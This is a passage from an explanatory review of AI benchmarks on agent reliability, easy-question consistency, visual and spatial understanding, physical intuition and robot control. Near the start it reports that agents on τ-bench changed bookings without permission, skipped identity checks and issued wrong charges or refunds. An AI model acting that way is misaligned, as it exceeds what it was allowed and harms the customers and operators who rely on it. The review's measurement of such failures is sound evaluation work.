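The overall score is weaker evidence than the low outcome consistency, which measures only whether the agent succeeds. The overall score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The two robustness measures on which most models were already near the maximum make up two ninths of the total, so that part could hardly rise. Another two ninths depends on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources in each run. An agent that always gets the right result in different ways would lose points there,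 although few users would mind.

Agents improved at following rules. On τ-bench, the most recent frontier models committed far fewer violations, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers reported safety separately because a rare but serious failure may not show up in an average.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and a different harness could give different results. An early preprint miscalculated outcome consistency. The 2026 conference version corrects the mistake, so its numbers may differ from those in older reports.

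### Humanity's First Exam

Agents have many chances to go wrong because they use tools and work through many steps. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam removes those complications by using easy questions that each require a single answer. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

In one question, the model has to count the mugs in the foreground of a coffee mug picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Other questions involve simple arithmetic, following an unusual formatting instruction, or manipulating symbols by a fixed rule.

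To choose the questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes, and used a pilot set of 500 questions to identify 23 narrow abilities. They then wrote new questions for each ability. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

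The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 abilities. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the main score, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

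Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, both leading ones and faster, cheaper ones. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which doesn't require every attempt to succeed. On family pass^4, which does, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Other models did far worse on the strict measure, family pass^4. Among 12 representative models, scores on it ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Scores on family pass@4, which gives credit for one success in several attempts, ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so they showed almost no difference between the models.

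Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% to miscounting objects.

The exam has 316 questions with images and 228 with only text, which explains only part of the imbalance. If each question had the same number of attempts, a question with an image produced, on average, nearly twice as many wrong answers as one without. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the errors unrelated to perception may also have occurred on questions with images.

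### Why errors repeat

If the 16 answers in a family were independent, the best model's score would make its success rate on each answer easy to calculate:

0.924^(1/16) ≈ 0.995

If errors were independent, a model that answered correctly 99.5% of the time would pass 92.4% of families, one at 98% would pass about 72%, and one at 96% would pass about 52%. The top five models answered correctly only 96% to 98% of the time, yet they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families.

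They did better than the calculation predicts because their errors were concentrated in a few families. A single error is enough to fail a family, so a model that makes 16 errors in one family fails only that family, while a model that makes one error in each of 16 families fails all 16. Suppose the best model got 2% of its answers wrong. Since it passed 92.4% of families, those errors would all fall in the other 7.6%, and it would get about a quarter of its answers there wrong. That could happen if it almost always failed one of the four variations, or if it sometimes failed each of the four.

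Errors on questions about pictures can be expected to concentrate on particular questions, because all four attempts at a question use the same image. A model that miscounts the mugs once will probably miscount them again, but it may have no trouble with a variation in which the mugs are further apart.

Taking the majority answer from several attempts makes a system more reliable if its errors are random, but not if they are systematic. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts raises its success rate to 94%. But if it misreads a particular picture 80% of the time, the same vote makes a wrong answer more likely, because most of the five attempts will usually share the mistake.

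Agents seem to fail some tasks only some of the time and others every time, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. More attempts could help with tasks that an agent sometimes completes, but those it always fails require a more capable model or a different approach.

### What a score on easy questions means

The best model had a family pass^4 of 92.4%, but it was right on almost all single attempts. The exam contains only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which excludes everyday questions that models always answer correctly. The score therefore does not mean that the best model fails 8% of easy questions.

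The selection was not very strict, however, because five models with four attempts each had 20 chances to miss each question. If every model got a question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, the question would still have had a 46% chance of qualifying. The exam therefore probably mixes questions that some models regularly get wrong with questions that one model happened to miss once.

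Software engineers distinguish between tests that look for faults and tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies this distinction to language models and argues that testers should assess reliability for particular users and conditions. A test that resembles a user's normal work may reveal fewer new faults but give better evidence of how reliable the system will be for that user. Humanity's First Exam is good for exposing faults and ranking models, but an insurance company can't use it to estimate how often a model will misread its claim forms.

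The comparison with people is also less clear than the exam's name suggests. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete. But completing a task is much easier than giving 16 correct answers in a row, and people also miscount objects when they are tired or in a hurry. A perfect score may therefore be a reasonable goal for software even if people don't reach it themselves.

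Small differences between the leading models mean little, because with 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Rojas notes that Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

### Does greater capability make reliability redundant?

One objection to all these measures is that they may be redundant if accuracy is already measured. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so developers could focus on capability and get reliability as a result.

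Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but argue that it has little bearing on today's agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its users can find those tasks and give them to a person, but they can't do this if it fails a different set each time.

The mathematics supports this reply at low accuracy but not at high accuracy. An agent with average success rate a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy, the minimum is only 0.04, so we can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.92 at 98%, where the agent will be consistent almost regardless of how its failures are distributed.

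A stricter measure can still separate models at that level. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam differed by about 2 percentage points on single attempts and about 12 on family pass^4. A system that has to be right thousands of times a day will still make many errors if it fails only a few percent of the time.

Whether errors persist depends largely on whether the tasks stay the same. If a company uses a model to sort the same kinds of invoices every year, the errors may disappear as models improve. But people also give better models harder work. The tasks that agents complete 80% of the time have become considerably longer, but at every stage agents have completed some even longer tasks only half the time. Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep designing harder tests too, so imperfect accuracy on those tests should remain normal.

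Users can also accept more inconsistency when someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds without supervision.

There is some evidence that reliability on easy questions is improving quickly. Google's November 24, 2026 announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, claims that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the best model now scores close to the maximum on single attempts.

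The way Google chose the questions probably exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail 5% of easy questions, with no overlap. On a test made up only of the questions the first model fails, it would score 0% and the second would score 100%. The effect on Humanity's First Exam should be much weaker, because a question qualified if any of five models failed it once, but it still favours newer models over the ones Google used for the selection in May and June 2026. Google has also invited the public to submit questions that current models get wrong, and adding those to the exam would put those models at the same disadvantage. Easy questions that nobody had screened for failures would give a fairer estimate of progress.

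## Can AI models understand what they see and reason about space?

Multimodal models can match experts on exam questions that include diagrams, but they still misread ordinary scenes that people understand at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and video clips. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has equalled the human score of 0.586 on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which agents draw floor plans from photographs of apartments.

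These tests measure different abilities. To read the clock in a photograph of a kitchen, a model only has to see what the picture shows. To work out which kitchen door leads to the hallway shown in a second photograph, it has to combine the two views into one layout. To conclude from a pan boiling over that the cook has left the room, it has to infer something the picture doesn't show. The abilities overlap, since a model that overlooks the pan can't draw that conclusion.

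High scores on academic questions with images are weak evidence that models understand what they see or can reason about space. MMMU consists of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables. Stanford HAI put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2% on it in February 2026, within half a point of the best human experts. As Guo and colleagues point out, a detailed enough written description could replace the image in such questions, so the difficulty lies in reasoning about what the image shows.

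### Reading a clock

Reading an analogue clock takes no specialist knowledge and only simple arithmetic, yet most models remained bad at it throughout 2025. Stanford HAI describes an early study in which Saxena and colleagues tested seven models on 62 pictures of clocks and on separate questions about calendars. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, read 8% of the clocks correctly and got 43% of the calendar questions right. The reasoning model o1 got 80% of the calendar questions right but read only 5% of the clocks correctly, two fewer than GPT-4o.

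*ClockBench*, which Alek Safar released in 2025, is a larger test, with 720 questions on 180 clock designs. People score about 90%. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 12% at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 11% and GPT-5.2 scored 15%, so clock reading hardly improved in the months when AIME scores reached 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours on METR's software tasks, scored 9%. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%, more than three times GPT-5.2's score but still about 40 points below people.

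Models also make larger errors than people when they misread a clock. According to Stanford HAI, people who misread a clock had a median error of three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. People seem to misplace the minute hand slightly, whereas a model that is off by hours has probably misjudged the hour hand or confused the two hands. Arithmetic isn't the obstacle. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that when models read a clock correctly, they almost always answered follow-up questions correctly too, such as what the time would be in another time zone.

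Safar suggests that unusual clock designs may be rare in training data, and that a clock face may be hard to describe in words. Fu and colleagues tested the first idea by training models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the problem lies less in the training data than in how models combine visual cues, but the synthetic images may have been too similar to one another for the experiment to establish this.

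Clocks are one example of a wider problem. Guo and colleagues cite BabyVision, a test from January 2026, as evidence that models also fail at basic visual tasks that young children solve without effort.

### Working out where things are

Models also struggled with spatial layout in 2024 and 2025. VSI-Bench, a 2025 test of spatial memory, has about 5,000 questions on 288 videos of indoor scenes. The best model in its original evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.4%, according to *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026).

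SpatiaLab uses cluttered real-world images, which contain 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. Its 1,400 questions cover relative position, depth and hidden objects, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional geometry. For example, a model may have to judge whether a stack of objects is stable or which of two objects is nearer. Each question has a four-option multiple-choice version and an open-ended version.

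The best model in the multiple-choice version, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, compared with 87.6% for people. In the open-ended version, GPT-5-mini led the models with 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people. Wasi and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in questions about hidden objects, consistent scale and routes with several steps. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-5-mini did best on relative position (63%) and worst on size and scale (45%).

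These scores look different after a correction for guessing. If someone knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, their expected score with four options is:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

GPT-5-mini's multiple-choice score of 54.3% therefore corresponds to a k of 39%, almost the same as its open-ended score of 40.9%, so losing the chance to guess could explain the whole drop. The human multiple-choice score corresponds to a k of 83%, well above the human open-ended score of 64.9%. People evidently lost marks on the open-ended questions for some other reason, perhaps because they described a correct answer differently from the answer key. The human baseline depends heavily on the format, even with the same pictures and questions.

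SpatiaLab also provides little evidence about the strongest models of its time. Wasi and colleagues tested smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strongest Google model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 50.1% on the multiple-choice version, slightly less than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A model can also fail at spatial reasoning without misreading a picture. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) sets 22 kinds of task in which a model must return coordinates, connections or moves, which a program checks. In the simplest group, the model works out a structure from formal rules or a list of points. In another, it constructs an object that satisfies several conditions, such as a hemispherical shell of interlocking Lego bricks. The planning tasks require a sequence of actions, where each action changes the situation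 for the next.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6% overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.9%. All three did best on the simplest group of tasks (81% for Gemini 3 Pro) and worst on planning (39% for Gemini 3 Pro). The main results include no human scores, and many people would find some of these tasks very hard, so the test is better evidence of how the models fail than of how far they are behind people.

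A common failure was a solution in which each part looked plausible but the whole broke a rule. In one task, the model must divide a square into specified shapes using two line segments. One attempt applied the relevant geometry correctly and placed valid segments, but produced a four-sided shape where the task required a five-sided one. GPT-5.2 more often gave up or returned an empty answer.

Access to a Python interpreter and web search improved all three models' scores on the construction tasks, with GPT-5.2 gaining 15 points. The largest shared gain was on Delaunay triangulation, a particular way of joining points into triangles that a standard software library can compute. But with tools, GPT-5.2's planning score fell by 8 points, and no model solved any of the tasks that required ordering explosions to level a piece of terrain.

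### From apartment photographs to floor plans

In Blueprint-Bench 2, an agent receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and has to draw a floor plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doors between them. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep a notepad throughout to record what worked and which layouts are common.

Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. Andon Labs measures this with Jaccard similarity:

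J = connections in both plans / connections in at least one plan

If the real apartment has six connections and the agent draws five, four of them correct, the two plans together contain seven different connections, so J is 4/7, or 0.57. Another 20% of the score depends on the number of doors in each room, and the rest on the number of rooms and doors, how densely the rooms connect, and orientation. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

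The best score on Andon Labs' test has risen quickly, by about 0.04 per month. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored no better than a random plan. GPT-5.5, which was among the leaders when the test was released in May 2026, scored 0.362. Since then, Gemini 4 Argon has scored 0.544, and Gemini 4 Carbon has matched people at 0.586.

At launch, all models were about 90% accurate at counting rooms, so recognising a bedroom or a kitchen was already fairly easy. The weaker models failed to work out how the rooms connect, which requires recognising the same doorway or piece of furniture from two different sides.

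### What a scene implies

Humanity's Sixth Sense, which researchers at Scale AI, Elorian and the University of California, Santa Cruz published in October 2026, tests inferences that people make from a picture without much thought. One task shows the model a stop sign and a shop with a "WAL-MART" sign, and asks whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the two are vertically aligned. The reference answer is no. The T and the stop sign line up in the picture, but one is presumably nearer to the camera.

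Other questions are about what happened before a photograph was taken, what will happen next, whether a person can see or reach something, what people intend, or which person breaks a pattern. The test has 288 images and 234 silent videos.

Human annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three successive reviewers checked each one. The reviewers rejected questions that required expert knowledge, questions that could be answered just by looking closely enough at the picture, and questions whose answers were open to dispute. Only 15% of the tasks passed. Guo and colleagues describe no step that selected questions because models got them wrong, so the low scores are more informative than scores on a collection of known failures would be.

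Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks whether each answer meets all of the task's criteria. Most tasks have only one. The scores below are averages over three attempts at each task.

| Tasks | Humans | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 6.6% |
| Images | 94.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 2.4% |
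| Videos | 91.9% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 11.7% |
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 9.5% |
| Objects and space | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 5.5% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 4.8% |
| Patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 6.5% |

Social questions were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models, though people also found them slightly harder than most. Videos were harder than images for 23 models, by 7 points on average. Part of that gap may arise because many models receive a video as a series of still frames, at most 500 per clip. In the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, more than three seconds pass between frames, so a brief gesture may not appear in any of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 34% on the videos with 10 frames per clip and 52% with up to 500.

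The score of 6.6% without images or videos shows that few answers can be worked out from the wording alone. Guessing could probably score higher, however, because the researchers had told the model in this test to say when it didn't know rather than guess. The model still got 67 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only four of them every time. Most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it.

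Scores have risen quickly between some generations of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol scored about the same, at 30.0% and 31.2%, but GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, scored no higher than its predecessor. All the models date from 2026, so these results can't show whether the ability improved during 2025.

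### Why do models get these questions wrong?

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Claude attributed 53% to perception, where the model misread something visible, and 41% to "latent inference", where the model missed or misread something that the scene only implies. The model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion in only 5% of the wrong answers. The last two columns of the table show each cause's share of the wrong answers on images and on videos.

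| Main cause | Type | All | Images | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the decisive cue | Latent inference | 21.3% | 15.2% | 28.1% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 19.9% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | Perception | 12.2% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Misread which way something faces | Perception | 12.0% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space | Perception | 9.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
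| Misread motion or the order of events | Latent inference | 7.9% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Misread a hidden quantity, such as weight or tension | Latent inference | 7.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Misread intent, feelings or a relationship | Latent inference | 4.4% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Wrong conclusion from correct facts | Reasoning | 5.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

The low share for reasoning fits what ClockBench shows about arithmetic, but the exact split is uncertain, partly because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes without seeing the pictures. It had only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The largest category, missing the decisive cue, is also hard to classify. If a model overlooks a woman dropping her handkerchief, that could be a failure to see or a failure to infer. Moving the whole category to perception would raise perception's share from 53% to about 75%.

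Different models seemed to fail for the same reasons. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models' errors were labelled with the same main cause. The models may share weaknesses, but the labelling may exaggerate the agreement. For example, an error on a question about whether a car fits into a gap could easily be labelled "misjudged size" even if the model got something else wrong.

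Letting models examine the pictures more closely provides better evidence than interpreting their answers afterwards, because it changes what the models do. Guo and colleagues put four models into Claude Code or Codex, harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI in which a model can crop and enlarge an image or extract more frames from a video. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%, with 12 to 14 times as much reasoning. GPT-6 Astra improved only from 54.4% to 59.3%, but used far less computation. Models also did better on an earlier test, ZeroBench, when they could crop and zoom.

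Together, the four models missed the decisive cue in 110 cases, down from 154. They mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space in 101 cases, down from 102. Zooming can't correct this second mistake because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

Examining an image more closely can make a model's answer worse. In one question, a photograph shows a light bulb hanging above a bald man, and the model has to work out where the bulb would land relative to his body if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered in all three attempts that it would land behind him. With the tools in Claude Code, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, measured their positions from the pixels and drew a vertical line down the picture. The line passed through his head, so the model concluded that the bulb would hit him. It had noted that the bulb might hang further back but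 dismissed the possibility, although the lighting on the man's head showed that the bulb was behind him.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer another explanation for overlooked cues, arguing that models rarely look for evidence that the question doesn't mention. A person asked how tall a bottle is might notice an ID card beside it and use the card's known size as a scale. In preliminary checks, the commercial models recognised such objects every time and correctly answered 96% of factual questions about their properties. But when the question mentioned only the bottle, models often failed to use the card.

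This would explain why a model can describe a detail when asked about it and still fail to use it when it matters. It fits the many missed cues in Humanity's Sixth Sense and the gains from harnesses that encourage a model to keep looking. But the measurement test counts an estimate as correct only if it falls within a fixed margin, such as 5% or 10%, so a model could identify the card, use it sensibly and still fail because it misjudged the proportions.

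### Why do the two tests disagree?

Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't among the 25 models in Humanity's Sixth Sense, so its result there might also be higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Several other models have taken both tests:

| Model | Blueprint-Bench 2 | Share of human score | Humanity's Sixth Sense | Share of human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 | 25% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 | 52% | 30.5% | 33% |
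| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.386 | 66% | 41.6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 | 87% | 44.6% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 85% | 53.6% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got roughly half of the available marks on both Humanity's Sixth Sense and Blueprint-Bench 2. People scored close to the maximum on the first test but far from it on the second, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the tests comes from the human scores. The tests use different units, so the models' scores are only loosely comparable.

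That difference comes partly from how the researchers built the tests. Reviewers kept a question for Humanity's Sixth Sense only if they all agreed on the answer, which removes most questions that people would get wrong. Andon Labs's description of its test mentions no such selection of apartments. Matching people at combining 20 photographs into a floor plan is a real achievement, but people are not especially good at it, because the work is slow and strains their memory. Software can compare every pair of photographs without getting tired.

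The human score for floor plans is also imprecise. Andon Labs tested people on only 12 of the 50 apartments, and a different selection could easily have raised or lowered the average. The exact tie with Gemini 4 Carbon is a coincidence. A fair comparison would test people and the model on the same apartments and give people the same opportunity as the model to learn from one apartment to the next.

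The floor-plan scoring also ignores some spatial mistakes. Andon Labs accepts rotated and mirrored plans, so an agent that consistently confuses left and right can still get full marks. None of the score's six parts measures the rooms' relative sizes, although the agent has to draw them. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, by contrast, errors of size and direction accounted for about a third of wrong answers on images.

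Apartments also tend to have similar layouts. A bathroom usually opens onto a hallway or a bedroom, and an agent can use this knowledge when the photographs don't show clearly how rooms connect. The notepad helps it accumulate such rules. Few such rules would help with the falling letter T or the light bulb, where the answer depends on the details of a single scene. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is therefore good evidence that models can work out the arrangement of rooms in a familiar kind of building, but weaker evidence that they understand depth and direction in general.

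The automated grading is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers, which Claude Opus 5 had graded originally. The three graders agreed on more than 95% of answers and ranked the five models in the same order. The strictest grader's scores were about 2.4 points lower on average. The researchers also found no sign that Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers.

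Agreement among graders doesn't show that the reference answers are right, since no grader saw the pictures. Some answers are debatable. One question is about who is paying the least attention in a meeting. The reference answer is a woman looking down, but she could be reading her notes, and GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera. Even so, the 20 people who took the test lost only about 7 points in total, while GPT-6 Astra lost 46. If bad reference answers lower people's and models' scores equally, they can explain only a small part of the model's errors.

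That assumption is weakest for the social questions, because people from similar backgrounds may read a face or gesture the same way and still be wrong about what the person feels. Guo and colleagues accept this and treat scores on questions about intentions and emotions as a measure of agreement with their annotators.

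## Can AI models predict how physical objects behave?

Reasoning models are good at textbook physics but much worse at predicting what will happen in a particular scene. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested models in November 2026 by showing them drawings of chain reactions and asking who would die. The best models were right 75% of the time about the person whose fate depended on one small measurement. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

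A textbook problem might ask where a ball lands if it rolls off a table 1 metre high at 2 metres per second. The problem supplies the numbers, and two familiar formulas show that the ball falls for √(2 × 1/9.81) = 0.45 seconds and lands 0.9 metres from the table. Physical intuition means expecting the right outcome without calculating it. People who see a ball roll behind a sofa expect it to go on existing and to come out at the other end. They also expect unsupported objects to fall and solid ones to collide.

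Models do fairly well when a picture illustrates a single principle of mechanics. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 70% on questions about centres of mass and about levers, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 85% on Newton's first law. Random guessing would score about 25%.

### Can models recognise impossible events?

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a baby sees a physically possible event and an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. If babies look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that the babies expected something else.

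*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta, 2025) adapted this method to AI. Its test has 1,416 computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each. The videos that show impossible events break one of four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction, so a video in which it rolls straight on is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on. Because the same movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, a model can't succeed just by learning which movements look odd.

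The multimodal models had to classify each video as plausible or implausible. Bordes and colleagues also tested V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, video models from Meta that learn by predicting missing parts of videos. Because these models can't answer questions, they compared each model's prediction with what the video showed next and treated the size of the error as "surprise". An impossible video should produce a larger error than its possible counterpart.

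| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On IntPhys 2, every model was close to chance, even though Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most of them and reported the best result on the main set. The human score also benefits from being a majority vote among three viewers. If the viewers' errors were independent, 96% for the majority would correspond to about 89% for one person, still more than 30 points above any model.

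The multimodal models may have missed some events because they received only a sample of each video's frames. But most did worse with more frames, so a shortage of frames is unlikely to be the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are also several generations behind the models of late 2026, so their scores don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

### Predicting a chain reaction

Ferrara's drawings show ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes from the side, on a grid, with several people in the way. One person pushes a ball, and the model has to predict who dies. The 854 drawings form 427 pairs. The drawings in each pair differ in one measurement, such as the height of a ledge, and a physics simulator confirms that this changes the outcome for exactly one person.

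In one pair of drawings, a small ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, whose spikes hang above a person on the ground. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, the seesaw tips and the spikes kill the person, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip and the person survives. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but got the person's fate wrong in both drawings.

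| Model | Right about the person whose fate changes | The same, with the calculation written out | Both drawings in a pair entirely right, without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60% | 85% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came out about a year after Claude Opus 4.1 and was no better at the task, whereas OpenAI's newer models improved substantially. The comparison between the companies isn't exact, because Ferrara switched off the Claude models' tools but ran OpenAI's models in a read-only sandbox. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same way, so that difference can't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol.

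Ferrara used hints to find out where the models went wrong. On a subset of 124 drawings, telling Claude Opus 5.5 which step to think about raised its accuracy on the deciding person only from 59% to 65%, while writing out the necessary calculation without the result raised it to 91%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates hardly helped the three Claude 5.5 models, so misreading the drawing was not the main obstacle. Misreading the picture was the most common type of error in Humanity's Sixth Sense, but its photographs are much harder to read than Ferrara's line drawings on a grid.

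Ferrara concludes that the strongest models can use the deciding quantity but don't work it out on their own. The experiment doesn't show why. For the seesaw, the full hint includes an instruction to compare the turning effect of the ball with that of the empty seesaw, along with the value for the empty seesaw, about 1.85. In other scenes, it includes speeds that nobody could read from a still picture. A model that improves with this hint may have lacked the right method, or it may have had the method but estimated the speed badly.

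DominoBench also has no human scores. Its paired drawings differ by as little as a quarter of a grid square, so people relying on intuition might do badly too. The test is better evidence of how well models do rough calculations near a tipping point than of whether they have the everyday expectations that IntPhys 2 measures.

Models also do worse than people on tests that don't require such precision, including SpatiaLab's questions about stability and the questions about objects and space in Humanity's Sixth Sense (Guo et al.).

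Models have particular trouble with properties they can't see directly. In each pair of Physion++ videos, the objects start the final phase in the same positions, but the outcomes differ because of a hidden mechanical property, such as friction. A viewer has to infer the property from how the objects moved earlier. According to *PhysMind* (2026), GPT-5.5 got both videos right in 22.4% of pairs, about the same as random guessing (22.9%).

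Several tests published in 2026 cover only older models. In *WorldBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 49.7%, only slightly above chance. In *Beyond Static Vision* (2026), closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached at most 39.8% on a four-option task, where chance is 25%. Longer reasoning raised scores, but they remained low. PhysBench, a broader test of objects' properties, relations and movements, dates from 2025, so its original results are also a poor guide to current models.

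### Physics in generated video

Models that generate video have to predict, at least implicitly, how objects move. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from January 2025, uses real recordings to test whether these models follow the principles of solid mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat. Its original scores predate the current video generators.

Newer tests often have people or other AI models rate generated videos, and the two can disagree completely. *PhyGround* (2026) describes a video of a thrown frisbee that human raters gave 1 out of 5 for gravity. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 5, explaining that the frisbee fell "in a manner consistent with gravity". In a video of two colliding steel balls, people found the collision realistic (4.7), but Gemini gave it 1. A smaller model, PhyJudge-9B, agreed with people in both cases. These examples don't show how common such disagreements are, but they are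 a reason to distrust physics scores that rest only on a general-purpose model's judgement.

### Can language models direct robots?

A robot may drop a cup because its model chose a bad grip, its camera gave a poor view, or its gripper slipped. Researchers have to rule out the last two causes before attributing the failure to the model.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models at Andon Labs by having them direct a simple wheeled robot in tasks that were part of delivering butter to someone. The model could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photograph or go to a point on a map, and ordinary navigation software did the rest. Three people controlled the same robot with the same commands and completed 95% of the tasks, so the hardware was good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37% and GPT-5 30%. Each model had only 30 attempts,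 and Gemini's lead over Claude comes from a single attempt.

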